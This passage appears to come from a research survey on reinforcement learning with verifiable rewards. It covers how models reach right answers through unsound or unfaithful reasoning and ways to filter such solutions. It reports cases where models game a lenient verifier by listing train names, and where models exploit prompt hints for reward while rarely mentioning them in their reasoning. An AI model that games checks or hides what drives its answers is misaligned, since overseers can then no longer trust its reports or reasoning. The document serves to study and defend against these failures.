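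*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on 150 problems designed to require several connected insights, with Gemini 3 Pro marking each step. The highest score for final answers was 5.8 out of 10. A combined score, with 70% of its weight on the reasoning, averaged 4.36 and peaked at 5.14. Both scores cover wrong answers as well as right ones, so they don't show how many right answers had unsound reasoning. The scoring formula also took off points for solutions much longer or shorter than the reference, so a low score can reflect a solution's length as well as bad reasoning.

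### How strict "sound" should be

The counts differ partly because the studies used different rules.

| Source | Models | What counted as unsound | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones | 50% |
| *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | Qwen3-4B | Any of the six failures | 38% |
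| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3 | Errors or gaps beyond a permitted level | 30–40% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three models of 2026 | Any false statement, but not a missing proof | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three models of 2026 | A false statement that undermines the argument | 1% |

The models and questions differ too, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the rules. But two solutions to one question in the Miracle Steps study show why the rules matter. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find the starting point.

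The model trained on final answers undid six single moves instead of six full rounds, so it went back only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because two rounds always return a point to where it was. If the process had run for four rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 3), which is wrong. The second model noticed that two rounds cancel out and correctly concluded that six rounds change nothing, then made an arithmetic slip while checking its answer. The study counts both solutions as spurious, but only the first would fail with four rounds. The second solution's argument justifies its answer and was complete before the slip.

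Outcome irrelevance and neglected preconditions are the two kinds of flaw most likely to be harmless. If the 131 sorted solutions are among the 152 spurious ones, excluding these two kinds lowers the share of right answers counted as spurious from 38% to roughly 20% to 26%, depending on what the 21 unsorted solutions were. Counting only Miracle Steps and numerical coincidences lowers it to roughly 11% to 16%. The categories are too loose for an exact figure, because an unchecked division by x can be harmless on one question and lose a solution on another.

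Changing the question is a good way to detect answers that were right by coincidence, but it is too lenient a test of whether the reasoning proves the answer. One of the 32 hard questions asks for the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row in a triangle of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out some early values, found that one repeated after 20 steps, and assumed without proof that the pattern would continue. This gave the right answer and would also work on many similar questions, but it will sometimes fail on a sequence that only looks periodic.

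How strictly to judge a solution's reasoning depends on what the solution is for. Someone who needs a proof should reject a solution that relies on an unproved pattern. For predicting what training will reinforce, it matters more how often a method reaches the right answer on other questions, and spotting patterns may do well by that measure. Neither purpose gives much reason to reject a solution for a false remark that its argument never uses.

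### Whether training raised the rate

These human counts show that models produce spurious solutions after training. They can't show where those solutions came from, because none of them compares the same model before and after training. Guo and colleagues take their results as a strong sign that rewarding only final answers encourages shortcuts, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B could have inherited the shortcuts from their base models.

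Ding and colleagues found with their automatic judge that, before RLVR, between 20% and 40% of the right answers from three models already contained flawed reasoning. One of the three was the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose flawed share stayed near 30% during training.

A steady overall share can still hide changes on individual questions. Ding and colleagues also grouped questions by pass rate and found that flawed reasoning was most common among right answers to questions the model rarely passed. As training raises the pass rate on hard questions, their solutions make up more of the total. Suppose 10% of the right answers to an easy question are spurious and 50% of those to a hard one, and training changes neither share (the numbers are invented):

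| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, easy question | 80% | 90% |
| Pass rate, hard question | 5% | 60% |
| Spurious share of all right answers | 12% | 26% |

The overall share doubles although nothing changes within either question. Li and colleagues found the same effect in their multiplication experiment, where the overall share of wrongly accepted answers would rise by about 6 points even if the mix on each question stayed fixed. They therefore calculate the share for each question before averaging. Similarly, the share in the Qwen run could have stayed at 30% because harder questions offset an improvement on each question.

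The clearest evidence that training can create shortcuts comes from a task with a looser check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A simple checker tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains' names. To detect such lists, they renamed the trains and checked the same output again, since a real rule still works after the names change and a list doesn't.

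They then trained two copies of one base model with the same recipe, one using the simple checker and the other using the stricter version with renamed trains. Partway through training with the simple checker, outputs began to pass the simple check more often than the stricter one, and the gap kept growing. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because everything else was the same, the simple checker must have caused the shortcuts. But a list of names isn't a correct answer to this task, so the simple checker was accepting wrong answers. There is much weaker evidence that training makes spurious solutions more common in ordinary mathematics, where they still have to reach the right number.

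## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The graders in those studies judged whether a solution's steps justify its answer. Whether the model used those steps to get the answer is a separate question. A *faithful trace* is written reasoning that reflects how the model arrived at its answer, and it can be sound or spurious. On the field-goal question, there are four possibilities:

| | The model gets 4 from the written equation | The model would answer 4 whatever it wrote |
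|---|---|---|
| Writes 40 − 36 = 4 | sound and faithful | sound but unfaithful |
| Writes 41 − 37 = 4 | spurious but faithful | spurious and unfaithful |

Reading the solution can distinguish the rows but not the columns. To distinguish the columns, a researcher has to alter the written reasoning, for example by changing 36 to 35, and let the model finish. A model that uses the equation will answer 5, while one that has memorized the answer will still output 4. Miracle Steps, where the right answer appears after unrelated working, probably belong in the bottom right cell.

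### Credit for text that did nothing

RLVR gives the same credit to every token in a sample. In the version that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write out, each sample contributes

A × [∇log P(token 1) + ∇log P(token 2) + …],

where A is the sample's advantage and the sum covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the sample passes, the update pushes up an idle sentence with the same multiplier as the calculation that produced the answer.

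Over many samples, the updates to reasoning that doesn't affect the answer cancel out. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, whatever it writes first. A correct sample has an advantage of +0.4 and an incorrect one −0.6, so the average for any given trace is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Sound and unsound reasoning lead to the correct answer equally often, so a = b in the hit-rate theorem.

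On such a question, the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning over unsound reasoning. The traces can still change because of chance differences between batches or updates from other questions. The earlier sections' findings about how sound reasoning gets reinforced therefore assume that the answer depends on what the model writes.

### Two measures of whether reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested that assumption with two measures. The first, *causal importance*, comes from cutting the reasoning short. They keep only the first k tokens of a trace, force the model to answer, and record p_k, the probability it now gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens, and average over every possible cut:

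causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model's probability for its answer jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through the trace, the causal importance is 0.5. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, the causal importance is 0.

The second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether the trace alone is enough for a reader to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining reasoning and return an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't. A trace that contains only a plan to apply the rules of Sudoku should score 0, because without the puzzle the model has nothing to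 apply them to.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. Yu and colleagues print a trace from a model that was trained on competition mathematics and asked for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The trace describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, which also has an area of 4.5. A reader could get the right answer from this trace without seeing the question, even though the derivation is wrong.

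### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked exercises and puzzles. Each task had 20,000 examples. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a score below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with low scores seldom improved.

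Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called Futoshiki. By the end of training, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one score was high, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the model didn't need its reasoning on the low-scoring tasks, because the comparison doesn't involve cutting or editing any trace.

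The results were different for mathematics. On the hardest problems in MATH, training raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Sufficiency also generally improved on the ReasoningGym tasks when Yu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model. RLVR may therefore produce reasoning that doesn't affect the answer mainly when the model can learn to do the task without reasoning.

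### Worked examples and added rewards

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model couldn't yet write useful reasoning for some tasks, which would leave RLVR with nothing to reinforce. They chose eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero and had o3-mini, a stronger model, write worked solutions. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before. The approximate scores at the end were:

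| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Since the examples contained no final answers, the gain presumably came from learning how to work through the tasks.

The second fix needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

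reward = answer score + α × sufficiency, or answer score + β × causal importance.

A weight of 1 worked best in both cases. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

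The added rewards can still reinforce nonsense. In one task, the model had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the causal-importance reward, it wrote two lists of unexplained three-digit numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. An answer taken from invented numbers still depends on the trace, so it can earn that reward.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that when models that answer questions about images were trained with reinforcement learning, their reasoning often became less faithful. The researchers then tried another combined reward, giving credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning was consistent with it, but training collapsed onto shortcuts.

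In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead added a separate training stage that maximizes the mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning how much each reveals about the other. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative about their behaviour, this stage recovered most or all of the loss. Like Yu and colleagues' bonuses, it strengthens the link between reasoning and output without checking whether the reasoning is valid.

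### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the question and see whether the trace mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

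Outcome-based training improved these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The credit calculation would predict this, because if a model follows the hint whether or not it mentions it, both kinds of trace receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour disclosure.

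Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers classify responses. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 responses and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

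*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged hints far more often when they were equations than when they were bare answers. One possible reason is that a model has to work through an equation, which it does in writing, but can copy a bare answer silently. Even when a trace doesn't mention the hint, the model may have used the hint to choose an approach and then relied on its written steps to carry it out.

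### Contradictory justifications

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting biasing cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The second question in each pair reverses the first, so the correct answer to exactly one of them is yes.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example shown, the reason it gave was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time, the reason it gave was that comparing places on different continents isn't meaningful.

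Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure is only two pairs, perhaps partly because that model sometimes avoided a definite answer. On 27% of the questions, at least one of its responses settled on neither yes nor no.

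These contradictions might also arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the answer then follows faithfully from the wrong facts. For the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument, so this explanation could apply to many of them. It can't explain the 18% in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

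A bias towards answering no gives the right answer to one question in each pair. A checker would accept that answer, and training would reinforce the justification written for it, even if the bias had determined the answer. The checker would reject the answer to the other question, so training on both questions would work against the bias.

The researchers also studied correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They looked for clearly illogical steps that went unacknowledged in the trace and that a model identified as illogical when prompted separately. They call these steps unfaithful, but a model can make an ordinary mistake and still detect it on review. The examples are therefore better evidence of unsound reasoning than of the model reaching its answer some other way.

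### Faithfulness over the course of training

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small reasoning models through 800 steps of RLVR. They had another model read the traces and judge whether a hint or similar change to the prompt had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that this monitor identified by the share of other answers it correctly judged to be uninfluenced.

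Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then lowered it by 0.04. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. These figures somewhat overstate the early gains. Xiong and colleagues measured the first gain at its highest point and the later change from that peak, so random variation alone would make the early phase look better.

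As the score rose, the answer tokens tended to attend more to the question and less to the trace, which suggests that the gains didn't come from the models relying more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a trace could be a rationalization that only looks faithful. However, for one of the two models, the score correlated strongly with results from a more direct test, in which they changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it.

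Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from steps 200 to 2,600 of RLVR. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to school word problems and trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity.

The probes' accuracy barely changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint for one kind of error, and their scores for the other two kinds were similarly stable. Bangera and Gupta also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These scored 0.93 at the final answer but were close to guessing at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

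This result is narrower than the title suggests. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps, so the study would miss any earlier change, and accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the whole period. There was also little room for improvement, since the best probes scored 0.98 with more training data. The information needed to detect a planted error was therefore already there, but a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

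### When an unchanged answer doesn't mean idle reasoning

If cutting or corrupting a trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored its reasoning, but there are other explanations. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in each of a set of solutions with correct answers, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on GSM8K's school word problems and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model was less accurate. Changing a number in a multistep arithmetic problem from BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

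So the written steps seem to matter more on tasks the model finds hard. But when the answer stayed right after a step was corrupted, the model might have ignored the error or noticed and corrected it. A language model classified these cases, and the share it counted as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. Human annotators agreed most with the classifications from the instructions that gave the 89% figure, which suggests that most of the errors went unnoticed.

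A written step might describe the model's calculation accurately even if the model doesn't use it. Jia and Mu point out that their test measures whether the text controls the answer. It can't show whether the text reflects what the model computed internally. For example, a model could work out 40 − 36 before writing it down accurately, and not need the written version to reach its answer.

A model often reaches its answer well before it stops writing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models and found that 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off the traces of four reasoning models after each step and made the model answer at that point. On average, they could remove 61% to 93% of the steps from the end of a correct trace and still get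 the right answer.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish between a step that the model no longer needs and one that was pointless to write. Checking a calculation changes nothing if the calculation is right, but can correct the answer if the calculation is wrong. Their study included only traces with right answers and cut each one at the first point where the model, when forced to answer, answered correctly. An early lucky guess would therefore make all the later steps look redundant, even if the model would have changed its answer without them.

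Causal importance can mislead in the same way. If a model works out its answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking it, the score is at most 0.1, even though the written reasoning produced the answer. This probably doesn't explain Yu and colleagues' low scores, because their longer traces tended to score higher, and on the tasks with low scores on both measures, the model did as well when trained to write no reasoning.

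## Signals that separate sound from coincidental paths

If two paths earn the same reward on every training question, as 40 − 36 and 41 − 37 do on the field-goal question, we can't use that reward to tell them apart, however we divide it. We need either more information, such as a new question on which their answers differ, or a *prior*, a preference that the designer brings to training. Giving all accepted paths equal credit is also a prior, but it ignores what the paths contain.

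### Testing a path more than once

A path that is right by chance half the time has a (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen, chance of passing four independent tests. Suppose a search finds 1,000 programs for a true-or-false question. One is sound, and each of the others has an even chance of passing any test.

| Tests | Spurious programs expected to pass all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 62 |
| 10 | 1 |

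Four tests remove most of the spurious programs, but 62 remain alongside the sound one. The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. A program that fails only on pictures without a yellow object passes every test on pictures that have one.

Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, applied this idea to NLVR, a dataset that pairs each sentence about coloured shapes with four pictures. The model turns the sentence into a program that returns true or false for a picture. Goldman and colleagues rewarded the model only if the program was right about all four pictures. On the development set, their best system was right about all four for 67.4% of the sentences. When they rewarded each picture separately, this fell to 11.2%, and accuracy on single pictures was 58.2%, compared with 55.3% for always answering "true".

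The stricter reward wasn't enough on its own. The researchers' version of RANDOMER, trained from scratch, was right about all four pictures for only 7.1% of the sentences. The full system also needed a first round of training on about 6,000 examples, which the researchers generated from 106 sentence patterns they had matched to programs by hand.

A sound program passes every test, but a language model that reasons afresh each time will sometimes make mistakes. If sound reasoning passes each test 90% of the time, it passes all four tests 66% of the time. Guessing that passes each test 50% of the time passes all four only 6% of the time. Requiring all four passes therefore increases sound reasoning's advantage from 1.8 times to 10.5 times, but fewer samples receive any reward.

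### Altered tables

Most questions come with only one table or passage, so researchers have to create the extra tests. Pasupat and Liang generated new tables by resampling the cells in each column, while ensuring that anything the question named still appeared. In one altered version of the athlete's table, the last first-place finish is in China. The sound programs return China, but the spurious one that picks the first-place row with the largest time returns Germany.

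Nobody knows in advance the right answer for a new table, so people have to answer the question again. To limit this work, Pasupat and Liang generated 30 tables per question and chose five for crowd workers. Programs that gave the same results on all 30 tables formed one class, and an average question had about 25,000 accepted programs in 1,237 classes. The best set of five tables splits these classes into many small groups, because the workers' answers then leave only one small group standing. If F is the number of classes in a group, the chosen set minimizes

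Σ F × log F,

summed over the groups. With eight classes and logarithms to base 2, two groups of four give 16 and four groups of two give 8, so the second split is better.

With perfect answers, the five tables eliminated 98.3% of the spurious programs. Real workers gave some wrong answers, and some of the altered tables made little sense, such as those in which people died before they were born. In 11.3% of the examples, the workers' answers eliminated every program, and in 9% they eliminated the sound ones. In the rest, they eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs. Allowing each program one disagreement reduced the total losses to 3% of examples, but it also reduced the share of spurious programs eliminated to 78%. Pasupat and Liang didn't train a model on the surviving programs, so their results don't show how much this pruning would improve accuracy.

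### Letting the candidates vote

Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, used a majority vote among the programs to filter them without needing new answers. On NLVR, they ran the accepted programs for a sentence on about 80 pictures belonging to similar sentences and treated the most common result for each picture as correct. They scored each program by the share of pictures on which it agreed with the majority and removed those that scored below 0.8. For example, a program that agreed on 50 of 80 pictures would score 0.625 and be removed.

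The share of test sentences for which the model got all four pictures right rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. Lee and colleagues also labelled the programs for 30 training sentences by hand. On average, 99.5% of the programs the filter removed were spurious, but the filter missed 60% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold removed 82% of the spurious programs but made the trained model worse, possibly because it removed too many sound programs early in training.

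The vote relies on the assumption that spurious programs disagree with one another more than sound ones do. This assumption fails for the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". The majority vote went to "at least two", so the program for "exactly two", which Lee and colleagues considered correct, scored 0.62. A program that only checked whether any box contained an object got a perfect score. The intended meaning is unclear, since Goldman and colleagues had counted "exactly two" as the mistake in similar sentences.

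The gain also depended on how Lee and colleagues weighted the votes. With equal votes, the test score was 74.1%, almost the same as without the filter. They reached 75.2% by using information about meaning, giving more weight to programs that contained the operations suggested by the sentence's words. Weighting by the model's own probabilities lowered the score to 72.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that this strengthened spurious programs to which the model already gave high probability, the same feedback loop that Guu and colleagues described.

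### Wrong options that attract wrong reasoning

Multiple-choice questions are easy to check and easy to guess. Some developers of RLVR models therefore discard them or remove the options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, kept the options and tried to improve the wrong ones, which test designers call *distractors*. They model the hit rate of unsound reasoning as

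b = (1 − λ) × s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options and λ is the weight given to random guessing. The remaining term, s, is how often unsound reasoning leads to the right option for some other reason, such as the distractors being obviously absurd. With invented values and λ = 0.5:

| Options | s | Unsound hit rate, b |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with weak distractors | 0.6 | 42.5% |
| 10, with weak distractors | 0.6 | 35.0% |
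| 4, with strong distractors | 0.2 | 22.5% |

Adding options reduces only the guessing term. Here, better distractors do more than six extra options.

Guo, Ge and colleagues measured the strength of each distractor by having the model answer each question many times and counting how often it chose that distractor. Another language model then wrote new distractors, and each replaced the weakest existing one if the first model chose it more often. They ran seven rounds of this on a set of medical exam questions.

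DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the reasoning in sampled responses was sound, and people checked its verdicts. Increasing the number of answer options from two to ten reduced the share of responses with a right answer and flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. Better distractors reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0%. These are shares of all responses, and harder options also reduce the number of right answers, so the share of accepted responses with flawed reasoning may have fallen by less.

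Across five medical test sets, training on the improved questions instead of the original ones raised average accuracy from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate experiment with two-option training questions, replacing random distractors with the strongest available raised Qwen2-7B's score only from 46.7% to 47.0%, while replacing them with the weakest lowered it to 39.9%. With the weakest distractors, the model also learned to write shorter responses.

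The seven rounds took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. The main danger is a distractor that is also correct. Of 35,000 attempts to write a distractor, 652 produced the right answer under another name, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1. Guo, Ge and colleagues added a check for this, because a missed case would penalize a model for sound reasoning.

### Whether the path fits the question

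A question contains clues about how to answer it, and most spurious programs don't use them. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "what nation scored the most points", asked about a table of rugby players. The sound program selects the nation in the row with the most points. A spurious one selects the nation in the row with the lowest index, which happens to be the same row.

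Their method, *policy shaping*, scores each program by taking the share of its table-specific words that also appear in the question and adding one point for every match from a list of 40 pairs, such as "most" with the operation Max. During the search for training programs, the method multiplies the model's probability for each program by e^(5 × score) and rescales. The sound program scores 2 because both of its table-specific words, "nation" and "points", are in the question and "most" matches Max. The spurious program uses "nation" and "index" and scores 0.5, because only "nation" is in the question. This difference raises the sound program's odds against the spurious one by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800.

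Misra and colleagues checked the top-ranked programs for 100 training questions at the end of training and found that 53 were spurious without policy shaping and 23 with it. Policy shaping also raised test accuracy from 43.7% to 49.7% under an update rule that trains on one accepted program per question, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% under marginal likelihood. Concentrating credit on one program improves accuracy more when something other than the model's own probability helps choose that program.

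But the word list is a crude guide. When Misra and colleagues built it into the final model instead of using it only to find training programs, accuracy on the development set fell from 44.1% to 37.1%. The list also can't help with the field-goal question, which contains none of the numbers in the competing equations.

Another signal is consistency, since a phrase should mean the same thing wherever it appears. Guu and colleagues hoped that training on many examples would alone enforce this. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) rewarded it directly in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*. They paired NLVR sentences that share a phrase, such as "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object". They used the model's attention, which indicates the words it drew on at each step, to find the operations in each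 program that came from the shared phrase.

The extra reward measures how much the two sets of operations overlap. If both programs use *yellow*, *above* and *black* for the phrase, the reward is 1. If one uses only *yellow*, all of its operations match, but it covers a third of the other program's. The reward is the F1 score, a standard way to combine these two proportions, which here is 0.5.

This reward raised the share of sentences judged correctly for all four pictures by 2.3 percentage points on the development set and 1.4 on the public test set. Gupta and colleagues had already gained more than eight points on each set with a simpler change, which was to redesign the programming language so that a phrase could have the same translation in every sentence. In the old language, "There is a tower" needed different operations depending on what came next, so even sound programs looked inconsistent.

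The shared phrases have to be chosen manually, and the researchers picked about ten groups. The method also rewards two programs that represent a phrase incorrectly in the same way. When Lee and colleagues later combined the consistency reward with a wider search, the reward no longer helped.

### Rebuilding the question from the solution

A spurious solution often answers some other question. The equation 41 − 37 would suit a question about how much longer a touchdown pass was than a field goal. Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, used this mismatch to choose training solutions. They added a second model, the *reconstructor*, which sees the passage and a solution and tries to predict the question. Training repeats two steps:

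1. Sample an accepted solution according to the main model's probabilities, and train the reconstructor to predict the question from it.
2. Find the accepted solution from which the reconstructor gives the actual question the highest probability, and train the main model on that one.

The second step has the form of hard EM, except that the reconstructor, not the main model, chooses the path. The reconstructor receives a pointer to where a number occurs in the passage, along with the meaning of the surrounding text, rather than a bare number like 40, so it can distinguish Bironas's 40-yard kick from any other 40.

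On the WikiSQL questions with the longest lists, where this method did far better than ordinary hard EM, its success depended on using a pretrained reconstructor. With that reconstructor, 46% of the main model's test queries matched the annotated ones, compared with only about 25% when the reconstructor had no earlier training. Answer accuracy was almost the same in both cases (68.4% and 67.5%), so measuring it alone would have missed most of the improvement.

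The method can go wrong at the first step, because the reconstructor learns from solutions that the main model samples. If most of those are spurious, it starts by learning to connect questions with spurious solutions. It can then correct the main model only if the sound connections are more regular and therefore easier to learn. The method also needs a list that contains a sound solution. It would be harder to apply to written reasoning, because a chain of thought can repeat the question, which would make reconstruction easy whatever the quality of the steps.

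### Rewarding the steps

The most direct approach is to judge the reasoning itself. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) is an early comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using GSM8K's school math problems. Both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But keeping reasoning errors low among the correct answers required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated it.

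*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* applies the idea to RLVR. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a *rubric*, a list of what a valid solution must establish. The rubrics target the six kinds of failure the researchers found in accepted solutions. A rubric might require a solution to show that an operation is allowed, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. Each rubric must work for any valid method, not just the one in the reference solution.

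Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores, first by imitation and then with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10. This model supplied the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base, replacing the usual reward of 0 or 1 for whether the final answer is correct.

Like CoT-Pass@K, *Verified Pass@N* counts only correct answers with sound reasoning, here as judged by Gemini. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model trained on final answers and 62.6% for the one trained with rubrics. Ordinary pass@1024 was also higher with rubrics, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%. Among the problems each model answered correctly at least once, the share with no verified solution was 54% for the model trained on final answers and 25% for the one trained with rubrics.

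The kinds of failure changed as well. Gemini's count of Miracle Steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases where the model failed to check that a step was allowed fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for mistakes.

The solutions that people labelled show a smaller improvement:

| Training reward | Right answers | Sound | Spurious | Spurious share |
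|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions but just as many spurious ones. Some of the spurious solutions may have had less serious flaws, since the labels don't distinguish a harmless slip from a Miracle Step. Even so, a third of the model's correct answers had flawed reasoning after training with a reward designed to prevent it. The large gain in Verified Pass@1024 is compatible with this, because a problem counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts is sound.

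### Penalties after the first mistake

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use step judgements for a different purpose, to find the correct opening steps in samples with wrong answers. Ordinary RLVR penalizes those steps along with the rest of the sample. In 3,000 rejected samples, they found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and that on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. For eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer when it continued from one of these correct openings.

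VPPO uses a judge only to locate the first error. Models that score every step often give noisy or biased scores, and it is unclear what a step's true score would be. The first error has a definite position, so researchers can test whether a judge finds it. VPPO then gives the tokens before the error a partial reward, α, and subtracts the group's average from all rewards.

Suppose a group contains four samples of equal length, one accepted and three rejected. Each rejected sample is correct for its first third, and α is 0.5. The accepted sample averages 1 and each rejected one averages 0.5/3, so the group average is 0.375. The advantages are:

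| Tokens | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Everything in the accepted sample | +0.625 |
| Rejected samples, before the first error | +0.125 |
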